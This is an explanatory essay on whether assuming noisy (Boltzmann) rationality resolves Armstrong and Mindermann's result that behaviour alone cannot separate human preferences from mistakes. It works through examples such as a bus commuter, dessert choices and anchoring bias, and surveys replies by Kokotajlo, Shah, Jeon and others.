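# Does assuming noisy rationality answer the no-free-lunch result for value learning?

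## Why behaviour alone does not show which actions are mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a score for good and bad results, and a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and infers the score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two uses that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had in mind when they posed the problem in 2000: modelling how people and animals learn, and supplying the score for a machine that has to act well in a particular field. A machine could copy an expert's actions instead, but Ng and Russell thought that the score is often a far more compact description of the expert's behaviour. Engineers have since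 applied the method to self-driving cars, inferring a score from recorded driving and using it on roads the recordings didn't cover.

AI safety researchers also became interested in inferring human wants from behaviour, because wants are hard to write down and behaviour is plentiful. But people forget, misjudge and put things off, and a machine that treats every action as evidence of a want will take these mistakes for wants too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, argued that no amount of observed behaviour can separate the two, and that preferring simpler explanations does not help either. Later researchers treat this finding as established. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it twice in passing, without argument. Most practical methods avoid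 the problem by fixing one model of human error in advance, usually that people tend to choose what they value more and slip at random. Whether that assumption is fair or arbitrary depends a good deal on what Armstrong and Mindermann proved and what they only argued.

### One commuter, many explanations

Anna takes the bus to work every weekday, whatever the weather, although she would arrive ten minutes sooner on foot. Perhaps she likes to read on the bus and is happy to arrive later, in which case she is making no mistake. But she may want to arrive early and wrongly believe that the bus is faster, or she may resolve every evening to walk for the exercise and give in every morning. In either of those cases, she makes a mistake every day. She behaves the same way in all three cases, so an onlooker who sees only her behaviour cannot tell whether taking the bus is a mistake.

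Armstrong and Mindermann split such stories into two parts, a reward function and a planner. A reward function describes what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation, say 1 for taking the bus in the rain and 0.2 for walking. A planner is the rule, biases included, that turns the person's reward function into behaviour. Anna's false belief about the bus and her weak will both belong to the planner. Her policy is a full description of what she does in every situation. A candidate explanation of Anna's behaviour is a planner-reward pair, and it fits if the planner p, applied to the reward function R, yields her policy π, written p(R) = π.

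The setting simplifies the observer's task. There are finitely many situations and actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person always takes the same action in a given situation. Most importantly, the observer already knows the whole policy, so any remaining ambiguity does not come from a lack of data.

The planner that most researchers assume is the noisy-rational model, or Boltzmann model, in which a person picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

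P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The situation is s, the action is a, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action in that situation, including its later consequences. The sum in the denominator covers every action a′ available to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose taking the bus is worth 1 to Anna and walking is worth 0. With β = 0, she takes the bus half the time. With β = 1, she takes it on about 73 mornings in 100, and with β = 10, she walks about once in 22,000 mornings.

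Cross and colleagues use the same exponential weighting, with k in place of β, to describe a machine of growing power instead of a fallible person. In their example with four states of the world, k = 0 leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, k = 1 shifts probability towards the two better states, and at k = 10 only the best state gains probability.

### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Even if Anna wanted to arrive late and soaked, some planner would turn that desire into riding the bus every morning, so her behaviour alone is not evidence for or against her having it.

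The theorem also shows that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. So if a researcher chooses in advance a planner flexible enough to produce Anna's behaviour, some set of wants will always fit that behaviour, and the good fit is no evidence that the planner was the right one.

Specialists already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the best course of action unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. A person observed in only one environment may also never face the choices that would reveal a preference, but more varied observation can reduce this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity between wants and errors is worse, because watching the person at many more tasks need not resolve it.

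They measure the damage by regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns and the most any policy could earn under the person's real reward function. Consider a reward function R and its negative, −R, which makes every good thing equally bad. Suppose the best policy in some environment earns 10 under R and the worst earns −10. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 10, while the best becomes the worst and earns −10. A policy that earns 4 under R falls 6 short of the best, but under −R it earns −4 and falls 14 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 20, the full distance from best to worst, so at least one must be 10 or more. A policy that earns 0 under both falls 10 short either way, and no policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

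Choosing the R for which the distance is greatest shows that, in general, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Knowing Anna's behaviour does not lower this bound, because R and −R each fit her behaviour under some planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann took the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which addresses a different problem, a machine whose reward channel may distort its score. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading. The robot might conclude that this reading is false and bake cakes instead, but perhaps the cake reading is false and the shower really is good. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed and the distortion cancels the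 reversal, so the robot receives identical readings in both. It fails to earn in one world what it earns in the other, and the factor of one half follows as before. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem. If the true reward might attach to either of two states and nothing indicates which, the safest policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value in either case.

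These results are unsurprising. Everitt and colleagues note that if every kind of distortion is possible, the readings have no connection with the truth, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede the same about planners. The bound also describes the worst case, in which wants can be arbitrarily strange. Anna, for example, almost certainly does not want to get soaked. The natural reply is that the planners in the proof are contrived and that a sensible method would discount contrived explanations.

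### Simplicity and the three degenerate pairs

That reply works for most problems of this kind. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, but when a straight line fits, it is shorter to describe and usually predicts better. Computer scientists make this idea exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. One might hope that among all the planner-reward pairs that fit Anna's behaviour, the one a reasonable acquaintance would give has the shortest program.

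Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that behaviour alone does not show which actions are mistakes. They give three degenerate pairs of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward function into actions. All three pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, but none gives a sensible account of what the person wants.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Anna |
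|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs her policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just takes the bus |
| Fully greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything but what she does and errs every time |

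Each of the three degenerate pairs is almost as short as any pair that fits Anna's policy can be. Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million symbols long. The indifferent pair needs that program, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function that always returns zero. In the greedy pair, the reward function runs the same program and returns 1 if the result matches the action in question, and the planner is one line that picks the action with the highest reward. Adding a couple of minus signs turns the greedy pair into the anti-rational one. No pair that fits Anna can be much shorter than a million symbols, because running its planner on its reward function produces her policy.

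How close the degenerate pairs come to the minimum length depends on the programming language. A designer could invent a language in which one symbol stands for the sensible account of Anna, which would make that account the shortest of all, but the designer would have to know the answer beforehand. To exclude such tailoring, the final version of the paper uses what it calls a c-reasonable language, in which a few basic manipulations of planners and reward functions (running one on the other, wrapping up the result, putting a minus sign in front) lengthen a program by no more than c. In such a language, some degenerate pair is provably at most about c longer than the shortest pair that fits. Running the shortest pair gives the policy, which can then be wrapped up as that degenerate pair.

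A companion result shows that negating both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, since the two reversals cancel. So whichever planner and reward function are the sensible pair, another pair of almost exactly the same complexity fits the behaviour equally well. In that pair, the person wants the opposite of everything and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

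An appendix to the paper gives a more realistic example than a person who plans backwards, in which opposite desires could explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged Bob's hand by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him with a big win, and have judged his hand by his manner, which suggests that he has the tens. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and under either one Alice acts rationally given her estimate of Bob's hand.

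An observer could look for other evidence, such as what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand. Most people would then feel sure of the answer, but Armstrong and Mindermann comment that people who judge one another this way already rely on many assumptions that behaviour did not supply. They also consider reading Alice's algorithm directly. A variable labelled "probability of winning, from the cards" would settle the question only if somebody had checked what the label refers to, and a brain has no labels.

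The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. They use a quantity that can be computed from any pair, the immediate reward of the person's action in each situation minus the highest immediate reward available. This roughly measures how far the person departs from greedy choice. It is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 everywhere for the anti-rational pair. For a sensible account of a human, it should vary irregularly across situations, partly because people have biases and partly because sensible people give up immediate rewards for later ones.

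A program for the sensible pair is enough to compute both the policy and this map. If the map is complicated and no short program can derive it from the policy, then the sensible pair must contain more information than the policy, and its program must be longer than the policy's. Because the argument depends on both conditions, the final version states the conclusion as a conjecture.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously favour the sensible pair. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to run Anna's whole policy once for every action it compares. The indifferent pair avoids this penalty because it runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs also avoid it, provided the planner may inspect the reward function's code, recognise that it is a wrapper around a policy, and run the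 policy directly. Others had suggested to them that the planner and the reward function should be of comparable complexity. That would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### A reviewer's complaints and Kokotajlo's reply

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018, along with the anonymous reviews. One reviewer praised the paper's originality and general scope. Another found it very abstract, noted that it involved no human subjects, and observed that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they are not guaranteed to find the true reward function.

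The third reviewer wrote that the regret theorem was already in Everitt and colleagues, since replacing their distortion of the reward with the planner gives the same theorem with little work. The reply did not change the reviewer's mind on that point. The complaint about credit is fair, but it does not affect whether the theorem is true. The paper does call its result analogous to the earlier one.

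The other complaint was more serious. The version under review used a constant C for the complexity of the basic manipulations but never said how large C might be. Its theorem allowed for a number of simpler pairs that grew as 2 to the power 4C, so each extra unit of C multiplied by sixteen the number of pairs that might be simpler than the degenerate ones. To show that the sensible pair was longer, it assumed that the map of biases added more than 5C to the length of the policy, and the reviewer thought the five was chosen to make the proof work. The authors' explanation of why the map should be complex convinced the reviewer, who raised the score but advised them to put less weight on the regret theorem and more on simplicity. The final version, which uses c-reasonable languages and labels its conjecture as such, is more careful but still gives no value for c. A small c seems likely, because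 in an ordinary programming language the manipulations take a few lines each, while a program for human behaviour must be enormous.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, questioned the unproved step in an online exchange with Armstrong. He asked what would follow if the sensible pair were the shortest way of generating the policy. Human behaviour may well come from something like wants passing through something like a planner, and a program that follows the real cause could be the most compact one there is. The shortest program for Anna's policy would then contain the sensible pair. The indifferent pair would be that same program plus a wrapper, which makes it slightly longer, so a strict preference for the shortest explanation would pick the sensible pair. Both proved results are compatible with this. The complexity of wants and biases is not an objection, because the shortest program for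 the policy may be just as complicated for the same reason.

Kokotajlo also thought that if the argument worked, it would work against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions. A degenerate alternative has no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

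Armstrong answered that the cases differ. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would have nothing left to do, whereas an observer who can predict Anna perfectly still has to divide her behaviour into wants and errors. Kokotajlo disputed this, saying that physicists also need their own division to work out what would have happened under other conditions. Armstrong's main answer returned to the map of biases. The sensible pair includes the information that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant first number on a later estimate, is a bias, and that paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not. He compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into one picture can be smaller than a file that unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one, unless the second is easy to derive from the first. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point at issue, since on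 his hypothesis the second picture is easy to derive. Armstrong granted that it might be, but noted that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive it, which he took as evidence that it is not.

Kokotajlo seems right that there is a gap, but the exchange gives little reason to think that his hypothesis fills it, and he did not believe it himself. He expected that better theories of the brain would explain behaviour by many components, with no clear division between wants and planner, and that people would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to. Even if the hypothesis held, the degenerate pairs would trail the sensible one by no more than c. If c is small, the sensible account of Anna only narrowly beats the account on which she wants nothing. A large c could allow a comfortable margin, but the reviewer's complaint would then apply again.

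Negating both the planner and the reward function would give an account of Anna's behaviour that is almost as simple as the original. Kokotajlo objected that if a preference for simplicity cannot tell a theory from its double negation, it must fail everywhere. In physics, though, choosing between the two does no harm, because a theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions as the original. The choice matters for a machine designed to give Anna what she wants, because it will act on the reward function alone, without the planner that cancelled the sign.

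### Normative assumptions and Hume's gap

If neither behaviour nor simplicity selects the sensible pair, selecting it requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which favours one planner-reward pair over another that yields the same policy. Because both pairs predict the same behaviour, a machine cannot learn the assumption by observing what the person does. The assumption has to come from outside, most simply as a judgment, made before seeing any data, that some pairs are more probable than others. Examples include "People do not want the opposite of everything they pursue" and "Anna is not indifferent to her whole life".

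Asking Anna does not solve this problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner outputs it just as it outputs her taking the bus. To learn from the answer, a machine needs some assumption about when people speak truthfully about themselves. The paper proposes a model of human truthfulness as an especially useful normative assumption, because it would let a machine treat the vast amount that people say about morality as evidence. People also constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree, though far from always, which the paper describes as encouraging. To agree this often, they must already share some normative assumptions.

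Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only report what is. Behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function corresponds to what ought to be. They also express the point in terms of probability. The probability of a reward function, given the behaviour, is an average over all possible planners, weighted by how probable each planner is, and the behaviour does not supply those weights.

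The parallel is good but not exact. What Anna wants seems to be a fact about her, though one that is hard to establish, and stating it need not imply that anyone should do anything. The "ought" enters when someone calls her bus ride a mistake, or builds a machine to give her what it infers she wants. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong described the division into planner and reward function as a stance that an observer takes towards a person, and denied that it is a natural fact about the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is harsher, arguing that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about what people do as instructions for what a machine should do, which it calls "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice".

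According to Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, a method must either assume how wants give rise to behaviour or learn it from examples in which the wants are already known. They favour learning from examples, but somebody has to know the wants to label them, so the assumption is made when the examples are labelled. One project they cite estimates a driver's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the driving alone does not show it, because a driver who meant to hit the obstacles would leave the same record.

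The other option is to fix the noisy-rational model, which by this definition is also a normative assumption. It excludes the indifferent planner, whose choices don't depend on wants, and with a positive β it also excludes the backwards planner, whose choices go against them. Anna takes the bus every morning, so under this model she values the bus more.

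## Fixing the noisy-rational model: what it settles and what it decides by assumption

Anna takes the bus every morning, so under the noisy-rational model her behaviour puts no upper limit on how much more she values it than walking. A person who varies gives an exact figure. Suppose Ben's canteen offers cake or fruit for dessert, and over several hundred lunches he takes the cake 80% of the time. Dividing the model's probability for cake by its probability for fruit cancels the denominators and leaves

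P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β · (Q(cake) − Q(fruit)))

Ben's ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so β times the difference in value must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference in value depends on which β the researcher picks.

| β | Value of cake minus value of fruit | What this implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | Prefers cake, and chooses fairly carefully |
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers cake by more, and chooses less carefully |
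| 0 | No difference fits | Would take each dessert half the time |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers fruit, and usually takes what he likes less |

The rows for β = 2, 1 and −1 all predict exactly 80%, so observing more lunches could not distinguish between them. Only β = 0 conflicts with what Ben does. The indifferent explanation, in which he wants nothing and just takes cake four times in five, also predicts exactly 80%.

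Fixing β at 1 rules out both the indifferent and the anti-rational explanations. If Ben valued the desserts equally, he would split his choices evenly, so he must prefer cake if he chooses it 80% of the time. This is probably right about Ben, but it is the researcher's normative assumption, because the lunches fit the excluded explanations just as well.

If Ben's β is the same in every situation, choosing β = 1 or β = 2 only changes the units in which his wants are measured. The choice matters once he chooses more carefully in some situations than in others. Suppose that in the evenings he picks a film over a book 70% of the time. With β = 1 throughout, the film is worth 0.85 more than the book, a smaller gap than the one between cake and fruit. If he is tired in the evenings and his β drops to 0.5, the film is worth 1.69 more, and a machine that could get him only the cake or only the film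 should switch to the film. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the noisy-rational model to many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching a robot off, and allows each kind its own β, so somebody has to specify how the βs compare.

### Which of Ben's desserts can be a mistake

With β positive, the option Ben takes more often is always the one he values more, because the ratio of the probabilities exceeds 1 only when the difference in value is above zero. So only his choices of fruit can be mistakes, and at β = 1 each bowl gives him 1.39 less value than cake would. Perhaps Ben has resolved to eat fruit for his health but gives in to cake on four days out of five. No positive β allows for this, however long the researcher watches him.

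The model can also treat a preference as a mistake. Ben may like cake best but want fruit every fifth day for a change. If the reward function depends only on which dessert he eats, it cannot represent this, and the model counts the fruit as a mistake. A machine acting on the inferred values would bring him cake every day. With fruit valued at 0, it would calculate that this raises his average reward from 1.11 to 1.39.

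Even the word "slip" is an interpretation of the formula. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the same formula for an agent that makes no errors. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus proportional to the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread, so it is zero for someone who always does the same thing and highest for someone who picks every option equally often. If the bonus is 1/β times the entropy, the agent's best possible behaviour follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. The paper includes the bonus because it makes the mathematics smoother and encourages exploration, not to describe what people want. But if the bonus were part of what Ben wants, with β = 1, his own mixture of cake and fruit would be worth 1.61 to him, and cake every day only 1.39. The machine should then leave Ben alone, whereas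 it should stop bringing fruit if his fruit choices are slips. The researcher has the same β and the same gap between cake and fruit under both interpretations.

### A reward function for every mixture

Two desserts give the reward function only one difference to explain. A full policy covers many situations, and if the reward may depend freely on the situation and the action, the noisy-rational model can explain nearly anything. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and set

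R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s)

Multiplying this reward by β and taking the exponential gives back π(a | s). These probabilities add up to 1 in each situation, so the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is 1, and the model reproduces the policy exactly. For Ben at β = 1, cake gets a reward of −0.22 and fruit gets −1.61, a difference of 1.39, as before.

This still holds when actions have later consequences. Cao and colleagues define the value of being in a situation as 1/β times the logarithm of the same denominator, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Every situation is therefore worth the same, so the person has no reason to plan, and the value of an action is just its immediate reward. Some researchers instead value a situation by the best action available in it, without the entropy bonus. The construction also works under that definition if they first divide each action's probability by that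 of the most frequent action in the situation.

This reward function resembles the one in the fully greedy pair, except that it depends on how often the person takes each action. As in that pair, the person never gives up anything now for something later. The program is also short, since it only has to run the policy and take a logarithm, so a preference for simplicity would not exclude it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that an AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational, and that "It would not be wrong." An AI that concluded they were noisily rational with β = 1 would not be wrong either.

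This freedom has limits. No finite reward exactly fits a person like Anna, who never walks, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The same is true of the policies in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs, because each policy allows only one action in each situation. A finite reward can come as close as anyone likes to fitting these cases, provided rewards can be large enough.

But Armstrong and Mindermann also keep rewards between −1 and 1. In a one-off choice between two options, the rewards can then differ by at most 2, so at β = 1 nobody takes the better option more than about 88% of the time. Rewards of 0.69 for cake and −0.69 for fruit still fit Ben's choices. No allowed rewards plausibly fit Anna's, because the chance of her taking the bus on 250 mornings in a row would be less than one in ten trillion. An observer would have to conclude that her β is larger. When rewards are bounded,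 behaviour therefore gives some evidence about the size of β, but none about its sign, since β = −5 with the rewards reversed predicts the same mornings as β = 5.

The exponential shape of the formula is another assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that using a different bonus for spreading one's choices leaves the conditions for recovering a reward unchanged but changes the reward recovered. If the bonus were minus half the sum of the squared probabilities, Ben's 80% would put the value of cake 0.6 above that of the other dessert, and with a gap of 1 he would choose cake every time. If Ben instead picked at random on a fixed share of days and chose the dessert he values more on the rest, his choices would show that he values cake more but not by how much. All of these models rank cake higher because each assumes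 that Ben tends to choose what he values more.

### Wants now and wants for later

Ben has to eat his cake at a table with his colleagues, while the fruit is easy to carry back to his desk. He might take cake for the taste or for the company. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy at a fixed β:

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the value of being in situation s, γ is a number below 1 by which the person discounts the future, and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the situation the action leads to. The function v can be anything. Setting it to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward.

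Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Ben takes cake 80% of the time, so the total value of choosing cake, consequences included, is 1.39 higher than that of choosing fruit. If being at the table is worth 2 more to him than being at his desk, the immediate reward for cake is 0.41 lower than for fruit (1.39 − 1.8 = −0.41). He likes fruit better and puts up with cake for the conversation. If the table is worth 2 less, the immediate reward for cake is 3.19 higher (1.39 + 1.8 = 3.19), and he likes cake enough to put up with his colleagues. Both cases produce the same choices, so the rule that the more frequent choice is the more valued one applies only to total value and can't identify which part of an option Ben wants.

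With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so one number per situation remains free. Many existing methods avoid this ambiguity implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that the widely used maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning in effect treats v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person does not look ahead.

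Watching Ben in a second environment can help. Suppose the canteen starts delivering both desserts to his desk. If he came for the company, he should now take fruit about 60% of the time, and if he came for the cake, he should take cake about 96% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer sees a person act on the same rewards under two discount rates, or in two environments that differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. The person's behavior could then contradict the noisy-rational model, which in a single environment could happen only if they ruled some action out entirely.

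The test cannot determine the sign of β, since reversing it along with every reward fits both environments equally well. The test also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. A researcher who lets the reward depend on which environment Ben is in can fit his choices perfectly again. The same problem came up when Daniel Filan interviewed Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah had suggested that a machine watching someone eat cake might wrongly infer that they did not care about a long life. Filan replied that the machine would also see the person put on a seat belt. Shah answered that a machine assuming perfect choices would then conclude that people mind violent accidents but do not mind dying of whatever cake causes. Adding such distinctions to the reward function can account for any apparent inconsistency.

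### The case for assuming it anyway

Needing an assumption is no objection to the noisy-rational model in particular, since every method needs one. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* grants that any specific model of human error will be wrong, because people are too complicated, but suggests that the outcome may still be good if the model is not too wrong. Armstrong sees little to dispute here. In *Is my result wrong?*, he describes disagreements in which he says that B does not follow without assuming A, and the other person replies that A is obviously true, so B is true. Both accept A and B and differ only in emphasis.

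A commenter on that post compared a person's values to the files on a computer. A physicist could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files, so an argument like Armstrong's would "prove" that computers have no files. But a rough assumption such as "files are what you see in the file viewer" gives the word a usable meaning. For values, the commenter proposed assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most other actions they could have taken.

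The commenter's assumption is hard to deny, but it is much weaker than the noisy-rational model. Cake and fruit are both better for Ben than nearly everything else he could do, such as throwing his dessert at the wall or refusing to eat for a week. The assumption therefore rules out a Ben who wants the opposite of everything he pursues, but it leaves open which dessert he values more. With a positive β, the noisy-rational model ranks every pair of options, including pairs as close as cake and fruit. "Obviously true" seems a fair description of the commenter's assumption, but I don't think it applies to the noisy-rational model.

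Jeon and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the exponential form. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They express this by fixing the person's average reward below the maximum. Many patterns of choice have the same average. If cake is worth 2 to Ben, fruit 1 and jelly 0, he can average 1.5 by alternating between cake and fruit, or by taking cake three times in four and jelly otherwise. Of these patterns, Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in information that the researcher does not have. The result is always the Boltzmann formula. In Ben's case, β is about 0.83, and he takes cake 61.6% of the time, fruit 26.8% and jelly 11.6%.

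The argument determines the shape of the formula but not the sign of β. If Ben averaged 0.5, the same reasoning would give β = −0.83 and put jelly first. Jeon and colleagues' table of human types runs from perfectly rational (β = ∞) through random to anti-rational (β = −∞). To get a positive β, the researcher has to assume that Ben chooses better than he would at random, which nobody can check without already knowing what the desserts are worth to him. The appeal to missing information is also limited, because psychologists know a good deal about how people err, and a researcher with that knowledge has no reason to prefer the distribution that leaves it out.

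The psychologist Duncan Luce, whom Jeon and colleagues cite, derived a formula of this kind in a different way in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If Ben chooses cake over fruit at odds of 4 to 1, those odds should stay the same when jelly is also available. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive number, with the probability of choosing it proportional to that number. Writing these numbers as exponentials of value gives the Boltzmann formula.

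Near-duplicates are a well-known problem for the axiom. Adding a second, identical slice of cake would make the odds 4 to 4 to 1 and cut the predicted chance that Ben picks fruit from 20% to 11%, although nothing that matters to him would have changed. A larger problem for inferring what Ben wants is that Luce's numbers measure how strongly an option attracts choices, so the axiom could hold perfectly even if Ben were drawn to cake against his better judgment.

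Shah's defence is more modest. He said a model needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann model is a reasonable way to do both. Filan had suggested that the variety of human biases might be a reason to use a model with as few assumptions as possible. Shah noted that the model with the fewest assumptions is random choice, from which nobody could learn what people want.

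The first requirement is easy to accept. If the hypothesis that Ben loves cake gave fruit a probability of zero, seeing him choose fruit once would rule out the hypothesis permanently. The second is the disputed assumption, and it is false of the Ben who has resolved to eat fruit. Shah conceded that when people err systematically, the model probably leads to the wrong reward, because it treats their mistakes as things they wanted.

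When a reviewer asked whether people really are Boltzmann-rational, Jeon and colleagues replied that the assumption was convenient and had proved useful, but was wrong, at least if applied naively. People who look irrational may be choosing sensibly given false beliefs about the world or a short planning horizon, and the team expected its framework to accommodate better models that account for this. They added that a machine may be able to detect when the assumption fails, because no reward function will then explain the person's choices well.

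Such a warning can work only if the researcher restricts the reward function. Jeon and colleagues do this in their illustrations, where a robot crosses a room and the reward depends only on staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Someone who avoided the rug only on Mondays would fit badly. If the reward can depend freely on situation and action, the log-policy construction fits anyone who gives every action some probability, so there is no warning. When there is a warning, it does not show whether the model of error is wrong or the list of features is too short.

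### Meaningless values and merely wrong ones

In a 2019 online discussion, a commenter told Armstrong that impossibility theorems of this type rarely matter in practice. The commenter argued that we can deduce nontrivial values if we assume that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. Armstrong replied that these would be the wrong values. He said that a preference for simple values leads towards people having no preferences at all, and that if "quite good" means noisy rationality, the inference will be badly wrong.

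The commenter then clarified that the aim was to move from null or meaningless values to values that are wrong but still correlated with the real ones. An AI pursuing them might produce drugged brains in vats, which nobody wants, but the commenter thought this would be closer to people's real values than a universe of paperclips. From there, researchers could refine their model of the limits on human rationality, or have an AI do it. Armstrong disagreed. He expected that noisy rationality, combined with a cap on the complexity of human rationality, would yield values that the commenter would also call meaningless. He said he was trying to think of a way to test this.

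Each of them is right about a different version of the method. If the reward function covers a few sensible features, and people mostly get what they want from those features, a positive β should produce values that correlate with their real ones. But if the reward function is unrestricted, the method can return the log-policy reward, under which Ben wants to do each thing exactly as often as he does it, and that is hardly more informative than saying he wants nothing.

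Refinement is the weaker part of the commenter's plan. Once a reward function reproduces Ben's policy exactly, further observation in the same environment cannot show that the function is wrong. Showing that would take a different kind of evidence, such as Ben's remark that he wishes he ate less cake, and a reason to give that remark more weight than what he eats at lunch.

### One number for tastes and biases

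Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. If so, no method can derive them from the policy without adding information, and the noisy-rational model adds a single number.

With the log-policy reward, anyone who knows Ben's policy and β can calculate how much reward he loses with each supposed slip. The loss is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of his most frequent option and that of the option he takes. At β = 1, this is 0 for cake and 1.39 for fruit. Doubling β halves every loss, and reversing its sign reverses every verdict. No value of β makes Ben's cake a mistake and Anna's bus ride a preference, because each is what that person does most often.

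People do make such distinctions case by case. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone bidding for chocolate. Suppose this bidder offers a euro more for milk chocolate than for dark, and also a euro more after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one. The two differences are equally regular and equally large. Most people would call the first a taste and the second a bias, but the bids alone give no basis for that distinction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* adds that a sensible account would also have to specify how strong the bias is in each case and explain why anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine.

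One reader objected that behaviour is full of detail unrelated to wants, so an account of biases and preferences could contain less information than the policy. Armstrong answered that "people always do what they want" explains all of the behaviour and is still simpler than any account that includes biases. The objection applies to everyday descriptions of people, which leave most of their behaviour unexplained. But Armstrong and Mindermann require an account that reproduces the whole policy, and the objection does not apply to that. If their conjecture is right and such an account contains more information than the policy, the noisy-rational model with a free reward function must get some of the division between biases and preferences wrong.

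*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* describes a person who values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus or minus about $5 of random noise. If someone first asks them for the last two digits of their social security number, their valuation becomes three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of that two-digit number, plus the noise. Someone whose digits are 80 will offer about $38.75, and someone whose digits are 10 will offer about $21.25. Two explanations fit this behavior equally well and are about equally complex. Either the keyboard is worth $25 to the person and the digits bias them, or the person has no bias and thinking of a higher number really makes the keyboard worth more to them.

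If we assume the planner is noisy but unbiased, only the second explanation remains. A machine that accepted it could try to benefit its owner by reciting "99" before handing over the keyboard. The researcher can prevent this by requiring that the reward not depend on the digits. But if the digits average 50, the inferred value is $31.25, which is still $6.25 too high. Adjusting the amount of noise does not lower it.

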